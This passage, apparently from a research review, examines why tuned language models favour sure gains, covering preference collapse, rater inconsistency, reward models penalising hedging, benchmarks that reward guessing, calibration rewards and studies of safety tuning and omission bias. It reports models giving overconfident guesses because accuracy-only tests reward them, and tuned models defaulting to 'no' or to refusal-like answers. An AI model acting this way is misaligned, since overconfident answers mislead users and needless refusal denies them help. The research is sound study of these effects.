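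In creative writing, the method raised diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of direct requests and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. When models played people asked to donate to charity, their donations were closer to real ones. Larger models benefited more. The method requires more computation, and weaker models sometimes wrote worse answers with it.

Later results are less encouraging. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) finds that the method does about as well as simply asking for many answers, or worse. On simple questions with up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possible answers with the plain request and 87% when it also had to give probabilities. Giving probabilities raised coverage by about one point for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried a related instruction, asking Zephyr for a story to which it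 would give a probability under 10%. These stories were no less predictable than its ordinary ones.

The method could still serve as a diagnostic for gambles. If a model takes the sure $3,000 every time but gives that answer a probability of 70% when asked, fine-tuning may have narrowed its answers without strengthening any preference. Researchers would need to check the stated figure against the base model, since a tuned model could be repeating the published result.

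### How a small majority can take over

Models can end up with one-sided answers even if raters have no typicality bias. Suppose the starting model gives two replies equal chances, 60% of raters prefer A, and β is 0.1. The starting odds of A are 1 and the raters' odds are 1.5, so the final odds are 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58. The trained model therefore picks A about 98% of the time, though only 60% of raters prefer it. Xiao and colleagues call cases like this, where training nearly eliminates a minority's preference, "preference collapse".

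The table shows how often the trained model gives reply A at the optimum:

| Starting model gives A | Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 80% | 50% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 80% | 40% | 73% | 64% | 6% |

Xiao and colleagues mainly discuss distortion from a lopsided starting model, as in the second row, where the raters are evenly divided but the model still gives A 80% of the time. In their tests with Llama-2-7B, the starting model usually assigned almost all the probability to one of two sampled replies, while the reward model was more evenly divided. They suspect that reply length contributes, because each added token lowers a text's probability.

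The third row shows why typicality bias and preference collapse should be distinguished. When answers are tied in quality, typicality bias strengthens the starting model's existing tendency, whereas preference collapse, when β is small, replaces that tendency with the raters' majority view. If a base model favours the gamble and its tuned version favours the sure sum, preference collapse is the more natural explanation.

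The 98/2 result assumes that training reaches the exact optimum and that the reward model reproduces the raters' split. In practice, developers often stop training early, and Xiao and colleagues concede that reward models are usually inaccurate, in which case β may correct the scale of the rewards instead of distorting them. Whether a model should match the split also depends on why the raters disagree. If they are judging which of two summaries is more accurate, the 40% may be wrong, and users would want the more accurate one every time. Xiao and colleagues want a model to match the raters' split only where the answer depends on opinion or taste, as it does with the sure $3,000.

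Their solution, preference matching regularisation, replaces the penalty for leaving the starting model with a bonus for varied answers. The objective becomes

Σ π(*y*) [*r*(*y*) − ln π(*y*)].

The same derivation, without π₀ and with β equal to 1, gives π(*y*) ∝ exp(*r*(*y*)), which is the raters' split under the Bradley-Terry model. If raters split 60/40 between two answers, the language model produces those answers in the same 60/40 ratio.

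The plain version failed badly on OPT-1.3B, a small language model. The output's perplexity, a measure of how unnatural the text is, was 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. Most possible strings of tokens are nonsense, and a reward model trained on sensible replies may not score them low enough to stop the model producing them. Xiao and colleagues therefore limited the bonus to replies that the starting model found reasonably likely. This version reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. But at one of the better settings for Llama, replies averaged 254 tokens instead of 108, and their measured diversity fell. Matching raters' preferences also copies their biases. If 80% of raters prefer the sure sum only because it sounds familiar, a perfectly matched model will recommend it 80% of the time.

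*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the goal of maximising average reward and describes the KL penalty as only restraining it. This agrees with the first row of the table, where the majority's share grows as the penalty weakens. The paper proposes dividing the reward for each outcome by its current probability, so that a model gains less from repeating what it already does often.

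### Could ratings teach a model to take the sure sum?

Both mechanisms describe how raters' choices between replies affect a model. They can explain the certainty effect, an irrational pattern in choices between gambles, only if raters also favour the smaller prize more strongly when it is guaranteed than when both prizes' probabilities are divided by four.

Raters might show a certainty effect in their ratings if they judged advice by what they would choose themselves. Suppose they split like the 1979 respondents, with 80% preferring the sure $3,000 in the first pair, but only 35% preferring the smaller prize in the second, where both chances of winning are quartered. With β = 0.1, a model that initially chose both options equally often would end up taking the smaller prize almost 100% of the time in the first pair and 0.2% in the second, for a bias score close to 1. Preference collapse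 could therefore create a strong certainty effect in a model that had none, which makes it a better candidate than typicality bias to explain text-davinci-003's score of 0.67.

But people may not judge advice that way. A reply that recommends the gamble after calculating its expected value as $3,200 may look more competent than one that recommends the sure $3,000, even to a rater who would take the $3,000. HelpSteer's ratings, like most measurements of typicality, cover replies to general requests, so they cannot show which of these two replies raters would prefer.

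An experiment by Ferrara and colleagues shows how readily a model learns a bias that raters share, whatever the bias is about. They signed pairs of replies with names that signal gender and race, then simulated 60 raters who tended to favour certain names. When two replies were equally good, a rater with the average bias would pick the one with the favoured kind of name about 73% of the time. After DPO, a model that initially had no preference used the favoured kind with a probability of 96%. Real raters in another dataset tended to favour longer replies, and DPO made the model's replies longer. If raters prefer prudent advice, a model could learn that preference in the same way, whether or not the advice is familiar.

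Ferrara and colleagues' method gives each rater a separate bias term. It removed 81% to 95% of the shift towards the planted names but only about half of the lengthening, and it requires someone to name the bias in advance. They prove that votes alone cannot distinguish a bias that all raters share from a real difference in quality, because adding the same amount to every rater's bias and subtracting it from the attribute's reward leaves every predicted vote unchanged. So if raters consistently prefer replies that recommend the sure $3,000, their votes cannot show whether they are biased towards caution or whether caution is good advice. The second is a serious possibility, since risk aversion is not irrational in itself.

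Preference tuning can change attitudes to risk when the training pairs are about gambles. Wang and colleagues used DPO to train models on lottery choices that followed a chosen utility function. On a questionnaire, the models' willingness to take financial risks changed most, while their answers about health, recreation, ethics and social life changed much less. If training on lotteries has little effect on other kinds of risk-taking, training on ratings of ordinary chat replies may have little effect on lottery choices, although weak transfer in one direction doesn't guarantee weak transfer in the other.

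Researchers could test whether ratings favour certainty without training a language model. They could write pairs of replies of equal length and similar wording, one recommending the smaller prize and the other the larger, for both the original gambles and the versions with quartered probabilities. They could then show the pairs to raters and score them with existing reward models. If the preference for replies recommending the smaller prize were no stronger when that prize was guaranteed, ratings of such advice would be an unlikely source of the certainty effect.

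### Ratings that express no settled preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that raters often have no preferences for the reward model to learn, contrary to what the discussion so far assumes. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that their answers can change almost at random when they are asked again months later. In other cases people form a preference only when they hear the question, and its wording affects which considerations come to mind.

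Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such cases in two datasets of human ratings on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot replies, they found 683 pairs in which one person had rated nearly identical exchanges, and in 20% of these pairs the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and then evasive. The researchers classed the first case as showing no real preference and the second as showing a preference formed on the spot.

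In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. Scores for two prompts with the same meaning but different wording differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. The more consistent raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, which suggests that inconsistency is not purely random. Some of that gap may come from the scale, because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent.

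If all raters chose at random between advice to take the sure $3,000 and advice to gamble, they would split 50/50, the two replies would have equal rewards, and the optimal model would keep its starting odds. Even a slight typicality bias would shift the odds towards the more familiar reply. If half the raters chose at random and the rest favoured the sure sum by 80 to 20, the overall split would be 65/35. With even starting odds and β = 0.1, the optimal model would then recommend the sure sum 99.8% of the time, so random answers from half the raters would not prevent preference collapse.

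Preferences formed on the spot are a particular concern with gambles. Kahneman and Tversky reversed the majority's choice by presenting the gamble as a two-stage game, without changing the final odds. Raters' judgments of advice could shift in the same way, and the reward model would then learn from the gamble's description as well as its payoffs.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people judge clear differences in quality fairly reliably, and that comparing two actual replies can be easier than answering an abstract question. Their data consist of scores for single items, whereas RLHF usually relies on comparisons. They also leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model. Researchers could find out how many raters have a settled preference about advice on gambles by asking them to compare the same two replies again a few weeks later.

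## Human raters and tests that penalise expressed doubt

Raters judge how a reply sounds as well as what it recommends. If they mark down replies that admit doubt, preference tuning will train a model to leave it out. A test can have the same effect without any raters if "I don't know" scores no better than a wrong answer. These pressures may or may not also affect the choice of the sure $3,000, which is a separate question.

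### How reward models score hedged replies

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested an open reward model, trained on human feedback data, with questions about capital cities. The model gave plain statements ("It's Nouakchott") an average score of 4.03, confident phrases ("I'm 100% certain") 0.82, and hedged ones ("I'm not sure, maybe") −1.86.

Readers take plain statements as confident, so the high score for plain statements does not mean that raters preferred a neutral tone. In another of the study's experiments, 25 people saw only the opening words of a reply to a hard trivia question and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. They relied on the reply nearly 90% of the time when it opened plainly, about as often as when it opened confidently. When it opened with a hedge, they looked up the answer about 90% of the time.

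Zhou and colleagues then examined four datasets used to train the reward model, one of them synthetic. Raters disliked hedging but did not favour added confidence. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected replies and 4.47% of chosen ones, and confident phrases were also slightly more common in rejected replies (2.95% against 2.72%). In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged replies 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than confident ones.

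The reward model penalised hedging far more than the raters did. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a score gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged replies means odds of about 360 to 1 in favour of the plain reply. If raters preferred plain replies by 54.5% to 45.5%, which is one way to read the 9% figure, the gap should have been about 0.18. The test may explain part of the difference, because the opening phrase made up most of each test reply, whereas the replies that raters compared also differed in many other ways.

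Reward models can also exaggerate a weak pattern in their data. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) added training pairs in which the better reply contained a list and the worse one did not. Adding only 0.7% raised the share of test pairs in which the reward model preferred the list from 51% to 77.5%. The experiment did not test hedging. But training with even an accurate reward model could turn raters' slight dislike of hedging into a strong habit of avoiding it. If raters preferred the plain reply to the hedged one 54.5% of the time, and the language model initially gave each equally often, the optimal model at β = 0.1 would give the plain reply 86% of the time.

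The wording of finished models fits this account. GPT-3 used more hedges than confident phrases, both as a base model and after instruction tuning, but text-davinci-003, which had also gone through RLHF, used more confident phrases than hedges. Llama 2's base and chat models differed in the same way. Zhou and colleagues conclude that RLHF is a key contributor, although OpenAI may have changed other things between the two tuned GPT-3 models.

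### What newer measurements show

Reward models newer than those of 2023 also penalise hedging. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the same reward model and four newer ones, which were close to the best available. The researchers added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. They held that a reward model that can do the task should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a direct wrong answer last. All five reward models preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer contained the hedge, their accuracy in choosing it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average.

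This bias was fairly easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues averaged each reward model's internal activations separately for hedged and direct answers, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents hedging. They then removed the component along that direction from the activations before the model scored an answer. Afterwards, each reward model preferred direct answers on questions it ranked correctly and hedged answers on questions it got wrong. Average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. The researchers did not measure how much of the original bias passes into language models trained on such scores.

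Training data can also make a reward model favour hedging. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes a model trained on pairs in which the better reply was longer and contained more hedges. The correlation between its preferences and the amount of hedging rose from 0.07 to 0.26.

Developers sometimes penalise hedging on purpose, because vague wording can let a model avoid being wrong. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, allows some hedges such as "possibly" and "might be" without penalty, then multiplies the reward by about 0.905 for each extra one. Five extra hedges reduce the reward to about 61% of what it would otherwise be.

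A model's wording can mislead for reasons other than feedback. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, simulated predictions from another system. The models had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely an event was, and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. They generally chose the same phrase when they saw the same case again, but did not reliably choose stronger phrases for higher numbers, especially when describing certainty. Giving them the summary statistics did not solve the problem. The models were describing uncertainty in another system's predictions, so reluctance to admit their own doubt cannot fully explain the errors.

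### When guessing always pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes how tests can make models overconfident even without human raters. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than an admission of doubt. For example, a random guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so it scores 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores zero.

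Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined work this way. The tenth, WildBench, grades replies from 1 to 10, but under its instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair reply that contains invented facts.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If an error costs *L* points, a guess earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*,

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). The table shows how the penalty affects a model that is 60% or 80% likely to be right:

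| Penalty for a wrong answer | Guess only if more likely to be right than | Average score at 60% | Average score at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Kalai and colleagues propose that existing benchmarks should state such a threshold in each question, so that a model can adjust its answers to it.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the paper, gives results that show how much the scoring rule matters. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. On accuracy alone, the older model scores higher. If each wrong answer loses *L* points, the average scores are 0.24 − 0.75*L* and 0.22 − 0.26*L*, so the newer model scores higher when *L* is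 above about 0.04. When *L* is 1, both models score below zero, which is the score a model would get by declining every question.

Tests influence models indirectly, through developers, who choose data and methods that raise scores. OpenAI says that evaluations do not directly cause false answers. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers can apply the same scoring rule directly, by giving a reward of one for a correct answer and zero for everything else.

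A 2026 follow-up in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, shows how accuracy scores can discourage a method that reduces errors. The researchers had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer each SimpleQA question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. All four models made fewer errors, but their accuracy also fell, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the question stated the scoring rule, the same check raised every model's score.

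### Ambiguous questions with a single answer

The same pressures may lead a model to choose one meaning of an ambiguous question without saying so. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model settles on one of a word's several legitimate meanings. This differs from Ellsberg's ambiguity, which concerns unknown odds. One of the paper's examples is a US insurance case that depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". A judge consulted ChatGPT, which answered some prompts with an unqualified yes and others with the opposite.

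Gur-Arieh and colleagues attribute models' preference for certainty partly to training that penalises hedging, but their paper is conceptual and does not measure the effect. Ordinary reward maximisation may be enough to produce this preference. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that it can concentrate a model's answers on a single output.

Suppose 60% of users who ask a certain question mean one thing and 40% mean another. In a test that accepts only the intended answer, a model that always answers according to the more common meaning scores 60%, while a model that asks what the user means scores zero unless the test lets the user respond or gives credit for the question.

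Human raters could give clarifying questions that credit, so whether they mark them down is a separate matter. The figures on hedging do not show whether they do, because Zhou and colleagues counted phrases of doubt, and a clarifying question such as "Do you need the money for rent?" contains none. A rater comparing single replies might prefer the one that gives an answer, or might see the question as a sign of care. OpenAI's guidelines for its models favour asking for clarification over giving confident information that may be wrong, but they do not show how raters score such replies.

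Penalising expressed doubt matters for gambles because the best advice depends on facts the user has not supplied. The January 2023 version of ChatGPT usually acknowledged this when comparing two lotteries with the same average payout.

### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Training can also reward a model for stating its doubt accurately. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Expected calibration error measures the average gap between the two.

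Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give a confidence *q* with each answer and used the reward

*R* = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward is

*p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*².

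The average reward has slope 2(*p* − *q*) with respect to *q*, so it is highest when the stated confidence *q* equals the true probability *p* of being right. A model that is 50% likely to be right receives 0.25 on average if it says so, and zero if it claims certainty. When the stated confidence equals the true probability, the average reward is *p*², so the model still gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

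Not every scoring rule has this second property. If a logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right and an honestly stated confidence of 50% would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model could do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a confidence of zero, which would score zero.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages, and then tested it on six other datasets as well:

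| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other datasets | Calibration error on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained only for correctness got 37% of HotpotQA answers wrong, with a calibration error of 0.37, and 46% wrong on the other datasets, with a calibration error of 0.46. A model that claimed 100% confidence in every answer would also have a calibration error equal to its error rate. No human had rated the model's replies, so a model can be badly overconfident without raters who dislike doubt. The base model was also overconfident when it had to state its confidence as a number. The finding that GPT-4 was calibrated before human feedback is based on a different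 measure, the probabilities the model assigned to the answer letters in multiple-choice questions.

Calibration training also worked on mathematics, where the error was 0.10, compared with 0.26 after training for correctness alone. It is less clear how well the training transfers to other kinds of questions. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) rewarded an instruction-tuned version of the same model using only the Brier score. Its calibration error fell from 42% to 16% on the kinds of factual questions used in training, but stayed at about 33% on school mathematics. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method to the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning as well as in its final answer.

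These rewards depend on checkable answers, so they could train a model to say how sure it is that most people take the $3,000, but not how sure it should be that a particular user ought to take it.

### From confident wording to the sure sum

Penalising doubt could make a model choose more often without changing which option it favours. Suppose that half of a model's replies say "it depends", 35% recommend the sure $3,000 and 15% recommend the gamble. If training removes the undecided replies and leaves the others in proportion, 70% will recommend the sure sum and 30% the gamble. The share for the sure sum doubles, but the ratio between the two shares stays the same. The bias score would also double, from 0.15 to 0.30, if half the replies to the quartered pair said "it depends" before training and 20% recommended the smaller prize. Researchers who counted only replies that made a choice would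 see no change.

A penalty on hedging could also favour the sure sum directly, because it is the only option whose result can be described without "might" or "probably". Suppose a model starts out recommending each option half the time, and hedges in 20% of its replies for the sure sum and 60% of its replies for the gamble. If training removed every hedged reply, two thirds of the remaining replies would recommend the sure sum. In the quartered pair, both prizes are unlikely, so hedges might be equally common for both options and the split would stay even. The model would then have a bias score of 0.17, having started with no bias.

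These figures are invented, and the mechanism depends on what a reward model counts as a hedge. A list of banned words treats "you might win nothing" the same as "I might be wrong", but the phrase Fein and colleagues tested expresses only the speaker's doubt. A reply can also recommend the gamble without any hedge, by saying that it is worth $3,200 on average. To test the mechanism directly, researchers could have a reward model score advice for and against the gamble, use Fein and colleagues' correction to remove the hedging component, and score the same replies again. If advice to take the sure sum still scored higher but by a smaller margin, the penalty on doubt would account for part of the original gap.

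Comparisons between models give mixed evidence on whether confident wording goes with a preference for certain options. In the GPT-3 family, the certainty score jumped and confident phrases overtook hedges between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, but undisclosed changes in training could explain either shift. GPT-3.5 is a counterexample. It had no clear preference for the sure $3,000 and leaned towards the riskier lottery, although Zhou and colleagues found that the GPT models strongly favoured confident phrases over hedges. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for both overconfidence and playing safe, but two models are too few to show whether the behaviours go together.

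The *Nature* experiment comes closer to a choice between a sure gain and a gamble. In one version, the model received 0.75 points for declining a question, one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. A model with an 80% chance of being right therefore faced the equivalent of the 1979 choice between a sure $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000. All four models declined more often as the credit for declining rose. But when that credit was 0.75 or 0.9 points, they still answered too often and averaged less than they would have earned by declining every question.

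A model that gave extra weight to a guarantee would have guessed too rarely. So would a model that disliked unknown odds, because the question did not state the model's chance of being right. The models most likely guessed too often because they overestimated that chance. If so, their overconfidence led them to turn down a sure gain. This error cannot arise in Kahneman and Tversky's gamble, because it states the odds.

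## Training for harmlessness and caution

Developers also train language models to be careful. The example replies may decline dangerous requests, warn about side effects or tell the user to see a doctor, and developers may ask raters to mark down replies that could cause harm. A model that has learned to be careful with medicines and explosives might be careful with money too. It would then take the sure $3,000 because that option carries no risk, whether or not raters find that choice familiar or plausible.

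Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, provide the main evidence for this account. They measured how willing 50 models were to take risks, then fine-tuned five models on examples of harmless, helpful and honest replies. They conclude that this tuning makes models more risk averse, and estimate that a 10% rise in a model's ethics score reduces its willingness to take risks by 2% to 8%.

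### Fifty models and five tests

Each model answered five questions 100 times. The first asked the model to call itself risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-loving, and the second to rate its willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. In the third, the model had $10 and could invest any part of it in a risky bet. The fourth offered six gambles, each with two equally likely payoffs, ranging from a guaranteed 28, through 24 or 36, up to 2 or 70. The fifth asked how much to put into a stock market fund instead of Treasury bonds, on a scale from 0 to 10.

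The bet in the third question loses the stake with a probability of 67% and wins two and a half times the stake with a probability of 33%. Each dollar therefore gains, on average,

0.33 × $2.50 − 0.67 × $1 = $0.155,

or 15.5 cents. Someone who cared only about expected value would invest all $10 and expect to finish with $11.55. The 50 models invested an average of $4.34.

Investing only part of the $10 can be rational. A person whose utility is the square root of their wealth, and who owns nothing but the $10, would invest about $1.29. With another $100 in the bank, the same person would invest all $10. The question gives no information about the model's other wealth, so a small investment could come from strong caution or from treating the $10 as its entire wealth.

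The wording is also ambiguous. If "win two and a half times the amount you bet" includes the returned stake, the bet loses 17.5 cents per dollar on average, and even a risk-neutral chooser should invest nothing. This may explain the answers of OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, which invested $4.10 on average with a standard deviation of $4.85. That is almost the largest standard deviation possible for answers between $0 and $10 with that average, so nearly all its answers must have been close to $0 or $10. A model that maximised expected value would produce this pattern if it interpreted the phrase differently on different occasions.

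Finished models did not rank in the same order on every test:

| Model | Self-rated willingness (0–10) | Invested out of $10 | Six gambles (1 = guaranteed, 6 = riskiest) | Market fund (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.63 | 3.86 | 3.68 | 7.22 |
| GPT-4 | 4.46 | 4.09 | 1.22 | 5.58 |
| GPT-4o | 5.86 | 3.39 | 2.73 | 6.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.30 | 9.56 | 2.71 | 6.87 |

GPT-4's average of 1.22 on the six gambles means that it took the guaranteed 28 in at least 78% of its answers, although the riskier options paid up to 36 on average. It was far more cautious than someone who values money by its square root and counts only these payoffs, who would take the fourth gamble. GPT-4's caution fits its preference for the sure $3,000 in the tests by Chen and colleagues, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's bolder choice also fits their results.

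The caution account fits Claude 3.5 Sonnet less well. Its developer, Anthropic, trains its models to be harmless, yet this one put nearly all its money into the risky bet. Models' descriptions of themselves are also unreliable. Zephyr-7B described itself as risk-averse in 99% of its answers, but its rating of its own willingness to take risks was the highest among the 50 models.

Ouyang and colleagues also compared the models' risk-taking with a safety ranking by the company Enkrypt AI. Models ranked as safer tended to be more cautious, but the relationship accounted for only about 9% of the variation in ranks on two of the tests. Higher-ranked models also differ from the others in size, age and developer, so the fine-tuning experiment is stronger evidence.

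### Tuning a model on 178 examples

The examples came from BIG-bench, a public collection of tests for language models. There were 58 about harmlessness, 59 about helpfulness and 61 about honesty, each pairing a good reply with a bad one. In one example, a user asks how to make a bomb, and the good reply declines to help. Ouyang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce good replies, and did not use a reward model.

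They studied Mistral-7B-Instruct most closely because it had received little safety training. Although they call it the base model, its developers had already tuned it to follow instructions. They made one version for each of the three traits and one trained on all 178 examples:

| Version of Mistral | Self-rated willingness | Invested out of $10 | Six gambles | Market fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
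| Before this tuning | 6.28 | 5.65 | 4.50 | 5.84 |
| Harmlessness | 6.27 | 3.62 | 4.05 | 5.40 |
| Helpfulness | 7.02 | 4.71 | 2.00 | 6.92 |
| Honesty | 6.03 | 3.77 | 2.00 | 6.26 |
| All three | 4.05 | 1.05 | 2.00 | 3.49 |

All four tuned versions called themselves risk-averse 100 times out of 100, but their other answers varied more. The version tuned on all three traits took less risk on every test, and invested nothing when it had $100 or $1,000 instead of $10. Tuning for harmlessness alone made a modest difference on three tests and none on the fourth. The versions tuned only for helpfulness or only for honesty put more into the market fund than the original model did.

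An earlier version of the study, *How Ethical Should AI Be?* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2024), used a bet that doubled the stake or lost it with equal chances. The model tuned on all three traits invested the least in that version too. But that bet had no expected gain, so refusing it cost nothing on average. The 2025 bet is more informative because refusing it gives up an expected gain, at least on the more favourable reading of its terms.

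The estimate of 2% to 8% comes from repeating the full tuning on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 as well as Mistral. A model's ethics score is the share of test questions on which it gave the better reply. For every ten-percentage-point rise in this score, investment in the risky bet fell by $0.81 out of $10, which Ouyang and colleagues report as 8%. The smallest fall was about a quarter of a point on the ten-point scale for the market fund. These percentages are shares of the whole scale. For a model that had been investing $4, a cut of $0.81 would be a fifth of its stake.

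Each regression uses more than 2,000 answers, but the ethics scores changed in only five models. Mistral's rose from about 51% to 98%, while GPT-4o's fell slightly because it was already high. With so few models, the estimate depends heavily on other differences between Mistral and GPT-4o. It also reflects the effect of adding a little tuning to finished models, which may differ from the effect of their developers' earlier safety training.

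### What the examples could have taught

Ouyang and colleagues checked whether the training data had taught caution directly by searching it for the word "risk", which appeared in some of the harmlessness examples but in none of the others. They conclude that the word did not cause the increase in caution, because the versions trained for helpfulness and honesty also became more cautious on some tests.

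That rules out only the simplest explanation. A model can learn to hold back from example replies that refuse a request or admit ignorance, even if those replies never use the word "risk". When a question asks how much to invest and requires a number, zero is the closest thing to a refusal. If the tuning worked this way, the model may have learned a way of replying that only looks like an attitude to money.

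The experiment also lacks a comparison model tuned on 178 ordinary examples, such as recipes and grammar corrections. Brief tuning on any small dataset can make a model's answers more rigid, and without that comparison the experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of the ethical content.

Some results do look rigid. Ouyang and colleagues told each version to be risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse before it chose. The version tuned on all three traits invested nothing in the risky bet whatever the instruction, which they interpret as lasting caution. But it also picked the second of the six gambles every time, even when told to avoid risk. A cautious chooser would have taken the first, which guaranteed 28. The options always appeared in the same order, so the model may have been picking the letter B regardless of the gamble.

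Training for harmlessness alone left this model easy to steer. It invested $9.00 when told to love risk and $0.10 when told to avoid it, a wider range than before tuning. On the six gambles, its choices averaged 5.37 under the first instruction, and it took the guaranteed option every time under the second. The helpfulness and honesty versions were harder to steer on some tests. Both picked the second gamble almost every time, whatever the instruction, and the honesty version also kept investing about $4 in the risky bet.

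Mistral also got worse at some other tasks. Its score fell from 70% to 17% on judging the sentiment of a text, and from 33% to 10% on riddles. The other four models did not show the same sharp drop in sentiment scores, so this problem may be specific to Mistral, but the most detailed results on risk also come from Mistral.

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the caution carried over to practical work by having the versions of Mistral read transcripts of companies' earnings calls and say how each firm planned to change its capital spending. The models answered on a scale from −1 (substantial decrease) to 1 (substantial increase). The average answer was 0.124 before tuning, 0.050 for the harmlessness version and 0.001 for the version tuned on all three traits. The researchers warn that such models could lead firms to invest too little.

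But the question was about what the firm planned, not whether it should take a risk. "No information is provided" counted as zero, so a model that became more cautious about drawing conclusions from a vague transcript would also give scores closer to zero. Scores from the three single-trait versions were more closely related to firms' later spending than the original model's scores, although adding any of them to a forecast based on the firms' accounts barely improved it.

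### Doing nothing in moral dilemmas

Caution can also mean leaving things as they are. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by an action more harshly than the same harm caused by doing nothing. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found a stronger omission bias in language models than in people.

Researchers first gave 22 dilemmas to 285 Americans and to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Some dilemmas pitted self-interest against the common good, such as whether to leave a job you hate but that helps many people. The researchers varied which option required action to separate a preference for helping others from a preference for doing nothing. People chose the altruistic option about half the time in either case. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them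 More Likely To Say No*, the models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing.

Two further studies, with 474 and 491 people, reworded the questions so that "yes" and "no" swapped meanings. Most models leaned towards "no" whichever course of action it supported. In everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum, the wording shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7. GPT-4o was an exception to the "no" bias, according to *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, an earlier preprint of the research.

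In the fourth study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the version tuned as a chatbot, and Centaur, which other researchers had tuned on data from psychology experiments. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that the chatbot showed strong omission and "no" biases, while the base model and Centaur did not.

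In the comparisons of certainty scores before and after instruction tuning, a base model can look unbiased because it has not learned what kind of answer to give. That is less likely to be the full explanation because Centaur had learned to answer experimental questions and still lacked the biases. Fine-tuning alone is therefore not enough to produce them, and the content of the tuning data must matter.

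Chatbot training combines example replies, human ratings and safety measures, and the comparison does not show which of these is responsible. Maier, one of the researchers, blamed efforts to match what the company and its users considered good behaviour, and said that judging replies by how positively people rate them cannot reliably detect such biases. Maier's view fits the account based on raters at least as well as the one based on caution.

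### Does "no" mean caution?

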